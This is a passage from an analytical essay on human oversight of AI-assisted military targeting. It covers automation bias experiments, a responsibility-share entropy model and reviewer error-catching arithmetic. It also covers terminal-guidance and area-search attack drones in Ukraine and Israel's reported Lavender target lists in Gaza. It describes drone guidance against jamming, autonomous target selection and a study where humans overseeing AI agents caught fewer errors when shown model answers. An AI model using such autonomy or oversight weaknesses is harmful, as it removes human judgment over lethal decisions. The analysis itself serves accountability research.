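Telling people that they are accountable also had little effect. Mosier, Skitka and Heers varied how far pilots who fly with electronic cockpit displays had to account for their performance, and found no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable of their own accord did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but the researchers made this comparison after the fact, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. The pilots also tended to remember seeing evidence that they would have expected but that had never been there. An officer's honest statement that "I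 checked" is therefore weak proof unless the system logs what the officer opened.

The other main proposal is better design. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from a case study of aviation that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends consistent designs that account for human limits. Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025) reviews the wider research. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary of that review, the designs that work best prompt people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

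The largest difference that might reflect training is between the West Point cadets and the civilians, at about ten percentage points when the AI was wrong. But participants were not randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets were better at identifying aircraft in practice, knew more about AI and took part in 2025, three years after the civilians. Statistical adjustment can account for some of these differences, but it cannot show that the academy's teaching caused the gap.

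### Whether volunteers predict trained crews

Horowitz and Kahn defended testing members of the public by arguing that there was no reason to expect them to identify aircraft differently from the junior personnel who do such work. The West Point results weaken that argument, because the cadets made far fewer errors of commission. Anyone who applies the robot experiments directly to a targeting cell is probably overestimating how readily its members would defer to a machine.

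But wrong computer advice can mislead experts too, and it has made radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately. Hawley's account of Patriot crews suggests that military training can increase deference if it teaches people to react quickly and trust the system. The cadets, by contrast, had studied responsible use of AI in class. They took the survey for a tiny amount of course credit and had never spent months watching one system give correct recommendations.

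That last difference may matter most. In the aircraft experiments the advice was wrong about half the time, and in the robot experiments it was no better than chance. A system used in a headquarters should be much more accurate. If it is wrong once in 100 recommendations, an officer may approve dozens of correct targets before seeing a wrong one, and may by then have stopped looking closely. A laboratory session of ten or twelve rounds can't reproduce this. Even if such sessions exaggerate how readily untrained people defer to an unreliable machine, they may understate how readily trained people defer to one that is usually right.

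### The missing experiment on coarse direction

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of coarse human direction. In the studies described here, people judged a particular aircraft, image, strike or person. None of the researchers varied how specific a person's instruction was before software chose the object, so the results concern how people review a choice that has already been made.

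*Don't blame me* (2026) comes closer in one respect, because it varies how much choice the machine leaves to the person and examines how this affects the person's moral responsibility. Its 274 participants watched video from a drone that ran into a critical situation. They then saw six possible actions, and in some conditions an AI system had greyed out several of them as unavailable. A test of coarse direction would instead vary how much choice the person leaves to the machine.

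Such an experiment could recruit officers with targeting experience and give them the same briefing and pictures. One group would direct the program to a particular truck, another to a particular convoy, and a third to any missile launcher within ten kilometres. The program would then propose the same objects to everyone, with the same evidence and time to decide. Four of the 40 proposals would be civilian trucks. Half the officers in each group would also get a new image from a separate sensor, to test whether independent evidence matters more than the original instruction.

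The main results would be the share of lorries each group approved and the share of real launchers it refused. To detect a rise in wrongly approved lorries from 10 to 20 per cent with reasonable reliability, the researchers would need about 200 decisions on lorries per group. That means at least 50 officers per group, and probably more, because one officer's four decisions are not independent of each other. To estimate what is lost when nobody reviews the program's choices, another group could let it strike without approval and then mark which objects they would have refused.

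The outcome is hard to predict. An officer who asked for "any launcher" may accept the proposed object too easily because it seems to answer the request. But an officer who named one truck may be too sure of it to question the program's match, as the Kabul strike cell was sure of its white Corolla. If the groups approved equal numbers of lorries, regulators would have reason to worry less about coarse instructions and more about the evidence and time available for review. If the third group approved many more, that would support firm limits on directions that name only a class of target.

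## A proposed measure of the operator's share in a decision

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, industrial engineers at Tel Aviv University, have proposed a way to calculate how much of a decision is still the person's, as a number between 0 and 1. Experiments that show how often people go along with a machine don't measure this. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), they apply the calculation to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves a person to engage or abort. They quote the policy sentence of Directive 3000.09 and argue that broad demands for a human in the loop are misleading, because a person can have the final say and still contribute very little.

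### From entropy to a score

The calculation uses *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain a result is before anyone sees it. The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A result with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise: one bit if its probability is 1/2, two bits if it is 1/4. Entropy is the average surprise over all possible results, weighted by how likely each one is:

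H = sum of p × log₂(1/p)

A bent coin that lands heads 95 times in 100 has an entropy of 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits. It is much easier to predict than a fair coin. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

Now let Z be the outcome for an object, strike or no strike, and let Y be the machine's classification of it. H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the outcome. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who already knows what the machine said. The operator's share is the second divided by the first:

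operator's share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Suppose a machine flags half of all objects as targets, and an operator agrees with it 95 per cent of the time, whether or not it has flagged the object. Half of all objects are then struck, so H(Z) is one bit. Someone who knows the machine's answer can predict the operator's correctly 95 per cent of the time, which leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty. The operator's share is therefore about 0.29. It drops to about 0.08 if the operator agrees 99 per cent of the time, and to zero if the operator always agrees. An operator who overrules the machine in one case in 20 scores 0.29, so the score is not the proportion of cases that the person decides.

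Douer and Meyer also calculate what the share would be if the operator combined the machine's answer with their own observations as well as possible. If the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, and both weigh mistakes the same way, the person's share falls below 20 per cent, because such an operator would mostly agree with the machine. The share is the same whether the operator must approve each attack or can only veto it. Sharkey ranks the veto below approval because of time pressure, which the model leaves out.

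### Measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested these predictions on students who played quality inspectors in a factory. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed a machine's classification. In the first experiment, 60 students each used two machines, one that classified 87 per cent of items correctly and one that classified 69 per cent correctly. Half the students had an easy version of the task and half a hard one.

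| Student's task | Machine | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | More accurate | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except when students had a hard task and a good machine. Those students overestimated their own ability and took nearly four times the share of the decision they should have. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangle and following the light. A second experiment with 30 students found almost the same gap, with a share of 43 per cent against a predicted 12.

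The students also rated how much they had contributed, and the average ratings closely followed the measured shares across the six experimental conditions. But the ratings depended more on how good a student thought the machine was than on how much the student had contributed. Most of the students were engineering undergraduates, and they learned after every decision whether they had been right, whereas targeting officers often don't.

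Other people can misjudge the operator's share too. In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) studied a cheese factory where a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty and the operator starts to wash it. The sensor is right in 99.975 per cent of alerts, so the cheapest policy is always to obey it, and the operator's calculated share is zero. When the researchers described a false alert that ruined a full tank, the shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and two managers and a production worker largely agreed. The researchers call these few responses anecdotal, but Douer and Meyer (2022) found a similar error in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*. Observers gave too little weight to what the system could do when they judged the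 user's share.

The operator's share of zero in the dairy depends on how much the milk is worth. By the factory's figures, when an operator doubts an alert, the alert is still correct more than 99 times in 100, and a needless check delays production by 15 minutes. Checking would be worthwhile only if the loss from a ruined tank were more than about 440 times the loss from the delay, and it is only about seven times as large. The harm from a wrong strike on a family's house could easily be more than 440 times the harm from a delay. The best policy would then be to check whenever in doubt, and the operator's share would no longer be zero, even with the same sensor and the same operator.

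### Influence without good judgment

A person who ignores the machine and flips a coin scores 1. The machine's answer doesn't help predict the outcome, so all the uncertainty remains, and the formula counts all of it as the person's share. This isn't a mathematical error, because Douer and Meyer present the score as a measure of causal contribution, not quality. But a regulator could not use a high score as proof of human judgment.

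The same problem arises with less extreme operators. Suppose the machine is wrong about 5 per cent of objects, equally often among those it flags and those it doesn't. One operator reverses exactly those errors, and another reverses 5 per cent of the machine's answers at random. Both score 0.29, although the first makes no mistakes and the second is wrong about 9.5 per cent of objects, nearly twice as many as the machine alone.

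The score also depends on which objects are included in the calculation. Suppose a program scans 50,000 buildings and nominates 1,000, and an officer rejects 50 of those and never looks at the rest. The officer's share is about 0.04 when calculated over all the buildings, but it is 1 over the nominations alone, because the program's answer for each of them is "target", which doesn't help predict which ones the officer will reject. A military that wanted to look good could report the second figure.

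Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, address part of the problem with two scores for a single past decision. The first compares how much the operator's own information and the machine's contributed to the operator's estimate. The second rates how reasonable the action was, given that estimate and how bad each kind of mistake would be. In their example, the machine reports a signal. Based on the machine's record alone, the signal is 72 per cent likely to be real. Based on the operator's own observation alone, it is 1 per cent likely. Combining the two gives 8 per cent, and the operator rejects the alert. The operator supplied 79 per cent of the information, and the rejection counts as fully reasonable even though the signal turns out to be real. If the operator had accepted the alert because of a coin toss, the second score would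 have been close to zero.

This is an improvement, but it judges the action by what the operator knew, not by what the operator should have found out. An officer who read only the program's recommendation could score zero for information and still count as fully reasonable in approving the strike. The legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target requires more than that. The result also depends on the number someone assigns to the harm of killing civilians relative to the harm of missing a launcher.

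### How much a coarse instruction settles

The model leaves the original instruction out of a person's share in the decision. If an officer asks for any missile launcher in a valley and a program picks the object without review, the program's pick fully determines the outcome, so the officer's share is zero. That seems too low, since the officer ruled out everything outside the valley.

A different calculation, given only as an illustration, includes the officer's instruction. Suppose the region contains 10,000 objects, all equally likely to be chosen. Singling out one takes log₂(10,000), or 13.3 bits. The instruction narrows the 10,000 to 200, a factor of 50, which supplies 5.6 bits. The software supplies the other 7.6 by picking one of the 200. By this measure, the officer's share is about 42 per cent. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) proposes a similar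 ratio for text that people write with AI, dividing the information shared by the human input and the output by all the information in the output.

The 42 per cent figure leaves out most of what matters about a strike. It would be the same whether all 200 objects were launchers or 199 were farm lorries. It also depends on how many objects analysts count at the start. If they counted a million in the region instead of 10,000, and the instruction still left the same 200, the person's share would rise to 62 per cent, though neither the officer nor the program had done anything differently. The measure also gives every bit equal weight, although the last few may decide whether the missile hits a launcher or a lorry.

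### What a reviewer can catch

A more useful number is the share of wrong strikes that remain after review. In another example, 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong. The reviewer mistakenly rejects 18 of the 900 valid ones (2 per cent), leaving 882.

| Wrong nominations caught | Strikes approved | Wrong strikes | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |
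| None | 982 | 100 | 10.2% |
| 30% | 952 | 70 | 7.4% |
| 80% | 902 | 20 | 2.2% |

A reviewer might catch none of the machine's errors because they read the same outdated record, the kind at issue in the 2026 school strike in Minab. Review then makes the result slightly worse, because it only removes some valid targets.

Real catch rates can be low even when people have time. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. They chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes. Where Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong, unaided groups of three people were right 36.7 per cent of the time. When the model showed people its three best answers with reasons, this fell to 20.6 per cent, although their overall accuracy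 barely changed. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't show that the assistance caused the drop. In the example above, if targeting officers caught errors at those two rates, 6.7 and 8.3 per cent of strikes respectively would be wrong.

A person may catch mistakes that a second program would miss. In the same study, human errors correlated less with a model's errors (0.41) than two different models' errors did with each other (0.60). But this difference is hard to use. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that combining human and AI answers improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone.

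Shared evidence can also make a reviewer too confident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat a machine's advice as separate from their own information when both draw on the same sources. Suppose an officer thinks a building is equally likely to be a workshop or a garage, then reads a report that would be three times as likely if the building were a workshop. The probability that it is a workshop rises to 75 per cent. A program that has read only the same report then recommends a strike. The recommendation adds no new evidence, but an officer who counts it as a second, independent report will raise the probability to 90 per cent. The paper proves that people who double count in this way can make worse decisions with informative advice than without it.

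New evidence would help the reviewer more than extra time with the same folder. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 of the 100 wrong nominations come from stale records and 40 from mistakes that a careful reader could find in the folder. A reviewer who finds 36 of the 40 leaves 6.8 per cent of strikes wrong. Unlimited time with the folder would lower this only to 6.4 per cent, while a fresh image that exposed 42 of the 60 stale records would lower it to 2.4 per cent.

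A program could do the independent check instead of a person. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), which discusses AI programs that review computer code, argues that a second program must both differ from the first and have something outside the code to check it against. In targeting, a new image could be that outside evidence. Even then, the checker may make some of the same errors as the system it checks. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that breast lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose on a mammogram are also hard for AI. It proposes that hospitals audit whether clinicians and AI fail on the same cases, which requires knowing the correct diagnoses. Militaries could run such an audit only on targets whose true nature they later established.

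### Reviewers and hours

Independent evidence is useful only if someone has time to look at it. One reviewer with 1,000 nominations to get through in 24 hours has 86 seconds for each, even working without breaks, and some reported reviews in Gaza were shorter. Spending half an hour on each would take 500 hours, which would require 63 people working eight-hour shifts that day.

Reviewers on the rota may also contribute less when they are tired. In *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, Saad and Meyer (2023) extend the model to decisions that change over time. They find a "Responsibility Cliff" because the human share is sensitive to a loss of detection ability through fatigue or other causes.

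A commander with too few reviewers can have them review fewer nominations rather than spend less time on each. Four people taking turns around the clock, one at a time, could review 48 nominations a day at half an hour each. On a list of 1,000, the other 952 would have to wait or go ahead with less scrutiny.

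## Drones that complete an attack after the operator picks a target or an area

The most common attack drones at the front in Ukraine are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. Jamming can cut off both the controls and the video, often just as the drone closes in, so a pilot who has looked carefully at a target can still lose control before the drone reaches it. Engineers in Ukraine and Russia have responded with software that completes the attack without the pilot.

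With *terminal guidance*, the pilot chooses a particular object by marking it, and the software steers the drone into it. With *area search*, an operator gives the drone a zone and usually a class of target, such as trucks, and the software chooses the object and steers the drone into it.

### From the pilot's switch to impact

Kateryna Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). She reports that Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings can also block the drone's radio signal. A drone that locks onto its target from outside the jammer's range can fly the last stretch without a radio link.

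One of the modules she describes, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, consists of a camera and a small computer and costs about $50 to $100. The pilot flies until the target appears in a magnified part of the video, then flips a switch, and a red square appears around the object. One algorithm then follows the object's image while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the object's outline. With VGI-9, another widely used system, the pilot can still make small corrections if the link holds, perhaps to hit a tank where its armour is thinnest.

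The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack near the occupied village of Borysivka. A surveillance drone had spotted signs of a Russian drone team in some abandoned warehouses, and jamming had defeated two attempts to hit them with ordinary drones. A pilot called Lipa tried again with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. His navigator checked the video and a digital map, and the two men agreed on a building. Lipa then flipped a switch to let the software steer. The drone lost contact on the way down but still hit the building, though it was unclear whether it harmed anyone.

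### What the hit rates measure

Ukrainian operators told Bondar that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots usually reach only 30 to 50 per cent. Overall, she puts the success rate at about 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it, so units with it could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, because a unit needs an average of about eight drones for one hit at a 12 per cent success rate and 1.3 at 75 per cent.

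The rates come from interviews, not from trials that held the pilots, targets and jamming constant, and no newer comparison of this kind appears to be public. But technicians told The New York Times in 2025 that AI-enhanced weapons were brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both accounts may be right, because Bondar counts a strike within a "reasonable radius" as a hit, and guided drones may reach a tank more often but miss its weak points.

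The figures also don't measure whether the pilot marked the right object. But when 80 or 90 per cent of drones fail, many crash somewhere nobody chose. If the pilot has identified the target correctly, terminal guidance makes the result more likely to match the pilot's decision.

### What Ukraine and Russia have fielded

Terminal guidance is now routine, although drones under full human control were still far more common in 2025. By the end of 2025, the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics had supplied more than 50,000 of its Underdog guidance modules to front-line units. Russia began using machine vision in 2023 with its Lancet-3 attack drone, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) reports that Russia now has drones and missiles that lock on automatically and keep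 homing after they lose contact with their operator.

Uses of area search are much harder to count. Ukraine officially fields no system that selects and engages targets without human involvement, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). But Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been dismissed as defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested such a drone in strikes on occupied Crimea. The drone had no radio link to a pilot and was not in mass production, according to Kramer's *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (2026).

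An earlier test may have taken place in 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, says his drones went to the front that year in "Terminator Mode", with no video or other link. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said in an interview quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. The ten drones reportedly killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). Kyiv has not confirmed this, and Kokhanovskyy says his company has not repeated the trial. By his description, the operators specified only an area, not a class of target.

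The most important uncertain case is the Hornet, a longer-range attack drone from Perennial Autonomy, the company Schmidt founded. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them against targets inside Russia in about three months. The Hornet has an optical system for detecting, tracking and engaging targets autonomously. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says this lets it select its own target once over Russian territory, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026). If crews routinely use it that way, Ukraine's official position is out of date. But crews may not use the autonomous mode, and there are no public figures on how often the software chooses the target.

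Russian descriptions of the Hornet don't settle whether its software chooses targets. Dmitry Kuzyakin, a Russian drone designer, said in July that its code chose the targets and that the drone could hit a bus full of children, according to Фещук's *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* (2026). In October he dismissed talk of "smart AI" and said the drone used preset algorithms to navigate and recognise objects, as Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) reported. He has an obvious interest in discrediting the weapon, but his two statements are compatible, because a simple recognition program can still choose what a drone hits.

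### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a small winged drone, killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officials and drone experts cited in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) said its operators had programmed it to fly to the station and then pick its own exact target, most likely propane tanks. Bondar told Kramer it would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

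The evidence for autonomy is fairly strong, although nearly all of it comes from the Ukrainian side. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer inside one drone, with unencrypted images of the terrain and code that showed the kinds of object the drone was trained to attack. Reporters photographed the same type of computer in two other recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed the identification.

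These deaths happened because the drone failed to get round a building near the station, hit a wall and exploded, not because of the software's choice of target. People had already decided to send it to a civilian site, and local air defence officials say that Russia has been aiming these test drones at pumps and propane tanks. A pilot with live video might have steered past the wall, or seen the people and turned away, though a pilot willing to attack a petrol station might equally have flown on.

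### After the last human look

A pilot using terminal guidance must look at the target before locking on, but may see nothing after that. NORDA's early modules guided the drone alone for the last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 that range had grown to 2,000 metres. For a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour, this increases the time between lock and impact from 14 seconds to 72. A person walking briskly covers about 20 metres in 14 seconds and more than 100 in 72. In the longer time, someone could leave a house and reach a car that was empty when the pilot locked on to it.

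The tracker can also switch to the wrong object. It searches each new video frame for whatever best matches the object it was following, so it may make a mistake when two similar vans pass each other or a truck disappears behind trees. In a NORDA demonstration that The New York Times describes, a drone repeatedly chased down a moving car whose driver was trying to evade it. But the demonstration took place in daylight, with a clear view and no other traffic that the software could mistake for the target. Designers must decide what a drone does once it has lost its target. If they program it to look for something similar, terminal guidance becomes area search over a small zone.

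Surrender is a particular problem because the law of war forbids attacking someone who has clearly surrendered. Bondar's paper opens with a captured Russian who saw only drones on the battlefield until he gave himself up to Ukrainian soldiers. A pilot watching the video can see raised hands and turn the drone away. Bondar describes no function in VGI-9 or The Fourth Law's module that recognises surrender or breaks off an attack when a civilian appears. Engineers could try to add surrender recognition, but enemy soldiers could then protect a tank by putting a dummy with raised arms beside it.

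Decoys usually do less harm. Both armies use inflatable tanks and fake artillery, and a pilot who marks one mostly wastes a drone. Software may help identify decoys, since Bondar reports that it can detect subtle differences that people miss.

The pilot needs a working radio link to abort a dive, and militaries buy these modules for attacks in which the link is likely to fail. NORDA's test pilot broke off two dives at the last moment, but his link was working.

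### Why some developers keep a person in the decision

Several Ukrainian systems automate nearly everything except the choice of target. SkyFall's P1-SUN Long interceptor can detect another drone 800 metres away but locks on only after an operator confirms the target, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026). Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* describes another interceptor that automates 95 per cent of the process of shooting down a Shahed attack drone but still has the operator select the target. These weapons attack uncrewed aircraft, so a mistake is less likely to kill someone than a mistake by a drone attacking targets on a road.

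Bondar found that Ukrainian forces left engagement decisions to people to preserve ethical and strategic judgment. Another reason, she adds, is that the software can behave unpredictably in combat and operators can't see how it reaches its conclusions. Some developers are uneasy about their work. Nazar Bigun, a co-founder of NORDA, whose module attacks only what a pilot has marked, said, "I think we created the monster." Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that another Ukrainian developer said the Minab school strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

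The technical reason will weaken as the software improves, and some companies are working towards that. One of them, The Fourth Law, hopes that pilots will eventually need only to launch a drone and assign it a point on the map. Pilots have become prime targets, so a weapon that doesn't need one could save Ukrainian lives. Some experts also argue that a weapon that can see its target is safer than an artillery shell, which can't. That is a good argument for replacing shells with such drones, but it doesn't help justify letting a drone search an area for a target that a pilot could have marked.

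Kramer (2026) reports in *Enter the killer robots* that Fedorov, while still minister, argued that "the risks are not as high as you think", and that his aides said the technology mostly identified equipment, not soldiers. That restriction would help, but Bondar lists infantry, civilian cars and minivans among the targets that software from at least one Ukrainian company, ZIR, can identify. Recognising a minivan doesn't establish who is inside, though near the front it may well be soldiers.

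### The five questions

| Question | Terminal guidance | Area search |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the particular object? | Yes, from video, though often of poor quality | None, unless the operator already knows what is in the zone |
| Time to weigh it? | Until the pilot locks on, within the limits of battery and jamming | Plenty before launch, but only to consider the zone and the class of target |
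| Independent evidence? | Sometimes, as when Lipa's team had a surveillance drone's report and a map | Perhaps about the zone; the object itself gets only the drone's own check |
| Power to refuse? | Yes before lock, and afterwards only if the link holds | Before launch, and later only if the drone has a working link |
| Did refusals change outcomes? | In a demonstration; no public combat record | No public record |

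### From marking an object to marking an area

Terminal guidance and area search can use the same camera, computer, tracking software and autopilot. In terminal guidance, the pilot selects the target with a cursor, while in area search a recognition program selects it within a boundary on a map. ZIR's module already detects targets by itself, and its open-source autopilot lets users upload a mission to find and attack targets in a specified zone. Removing the pilot's confirmation may therefore require only a software update. According to *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026), a Swedish drone has already picked and struck its own target inside an area that people had mapped.

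The size of the zone matters as much as the software. Suppose a pilot sees a missile truck parked by a road but expects jamming to stop the drone from locking on to it, so he draws a zone around it and orders the drone to hit a truck there. Lorries pass at random, one every two minutes on average, at 50 kilometres an hour, and the software can't tell them from the missile truck. If the zone covers 500 metres of road, it contains an average of 0.3 passing lorries when the drone arrives, and the drone has about an 86 per cent chance of picking the truck the pilot saw. If the zone covers ten kilometres, it contains an average of six lorries, and the chance falls to about 17 per cent. The pilot has seen a real target and given the same order in both cases, but in the larger zone the drone will probably hit a lorry he has never seen.

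The Hornet flew at a US military exercise in California in July 2026, so this is already a practical question for US forces. If the drone can both search an area for targets and hit a truck that an operator has marked, a promise by its crews to mark every target themselves would not exempt it from senior review under Directive 3000.09.

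## Israel's AI-generated target lists in Gaza

A drone that searches an area picks its target after launch, when a person may be unable to intervene. In the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli software reportedly proposed buildings and people in Gaza as targets before any aircraft took off, so officers had a chance to reject each proposal. Anonymous soldiers say that officers barely used that chance in the first weeks. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies this. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders can't fully check such claims without access to the IDF's systems.

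### Three tools and their instructions

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes as targets buildings and facilities that militants may be using. It can produce 100 targets a day, according to The Conversation. A former intelligence officer described it as enabling a "mass assassination factory" in an investigation by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call (excerpted in Longreads, 2023). Israeli and Palestinian journalists run +972.

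*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), a later investigation for the same two outlets, reports that the Lavender system gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Engineers trained it on data about known members, and it looks for other people with similar features, such as being in a messaging group with a known militant.

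The third tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracks people whom Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they enter the family home. Officers supply the names and the condition for an alert, and the software determines when and where an attack can happen. Abraham's sources said the army preferred to attack people at home because they were easier to find there. The alerts therefore tend to come when a man's family is with him.

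Commanders give Lavender coarse direction by setting a threshold, the score at which someone counts as a militant, and the software supplies the names. The sources said the threshold fell on days when the army was short of targets. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people score above 90, and 5 per cent of them are civilians. Another 10,000 score between 80 and 90, and 25 per cent of them are civilians. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 doubles the list, but the number of civilians wrongly marked rises sixfold, from 500 to 3,000.

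A target's rank determined how many bystanders the army allowed an attack to kill. The sources said the limit was 15 or 20 civilians for a junior operative, and that the army had on several occasions accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in an attack on a senior commander.

Political leaders also wanted more targets. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" Told that the army did not have that many approved, he reportedly said he didn't care about targets and told the army to bring down buildings. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, about 430 a day, compared with fewer than 150 a day in the 2014 war. These totals don't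 show how many of the targets came from software.

### The 20-second review

Abraham's account relies on six intelligence officers with first-hand experience of the tools. They said that in the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, along with their homes. The army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking the raw intelligence or why the system had chosen a name. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so the army assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake.

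This check could catch the error if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother. It also could not catch the error of flagging a policeman whose contacts resembled a fighter's.

According to the sources, the army approved this use of the lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand. They found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas, hence the reported error rate of 10 per cent. If the sample contained 300 names, the sampling error would be only about three percentage points either way. But the rate holds only for the threshold and the definition of a militant in use at the time, and the sources said that both changed. If the rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it. There is no public figure for how many of those 3,700 Israel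 attacked.

### The Israeli military's denial

The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) reproduces the IDF's reply. The IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, and said it was not a list of people approved for attack. It denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who might be one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions, and also require a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm from each strike. In a longer explanation, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) repeated that such technology supports intelligence analysts.

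The IDF has since responded to *NAZA*, a documentary that Abraham directed with Rachel Szor. The title is the military's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. On 11 September 2026, the day after the premiere, the IDF said that only people select and approve strikes. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, reports its more detailed reply of 1 October, which said that authorised intelligence officers identify targets, other specialists plan the strikes, and operational commanders decide whether to carry them out. The IDF also denied that any binding directive had ever automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk. A person in the film puts that number at 20 for a junior operative and 200 for a senior commander.

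Much of the IDF's account is compatible with what Abraham's sources described. An authorised officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has formally identified a target, and the commander who then orders the strike has made the decision. The accounts conflict over whether anyone examined each target independently. The IDF cites its directives, while the sources describe what officers did, so only records of the reviews could show whether officers followed the directives.

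The word "independently" is also ambiguous, because an analyst who rereads the intercepts behind Lavender's score makes a separate judgment but uses the same evidence.

| Question | Abraham's sources, on junior suspects | The IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the particular person? | Officers did not have to look at it | Analysts must examine each target |
| Time to weigh it? | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account | No published figure |
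| Independent evidence? | Little beyond a check that the target was male | An independent examination, but perhaps of the same intelligence |
| Power to refuse? | Yes, at least if the target was a woman | Yes |
| Did refusals change outcomes? | No figures | No published figures |

Israeli officers have been far more careful in other cases. In Ynet's *'The mission will be completed'*, an intelligence officer from a unit that hunts participants in the 7 October attack describes months of work before one strike. Just before the launch, the officer had to verify that the target was still there. The 20-second claim concerns junior suspects on a mass list, so this account doesn't refute it, but it shows that such haste was not universal.

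### What later evidence has added

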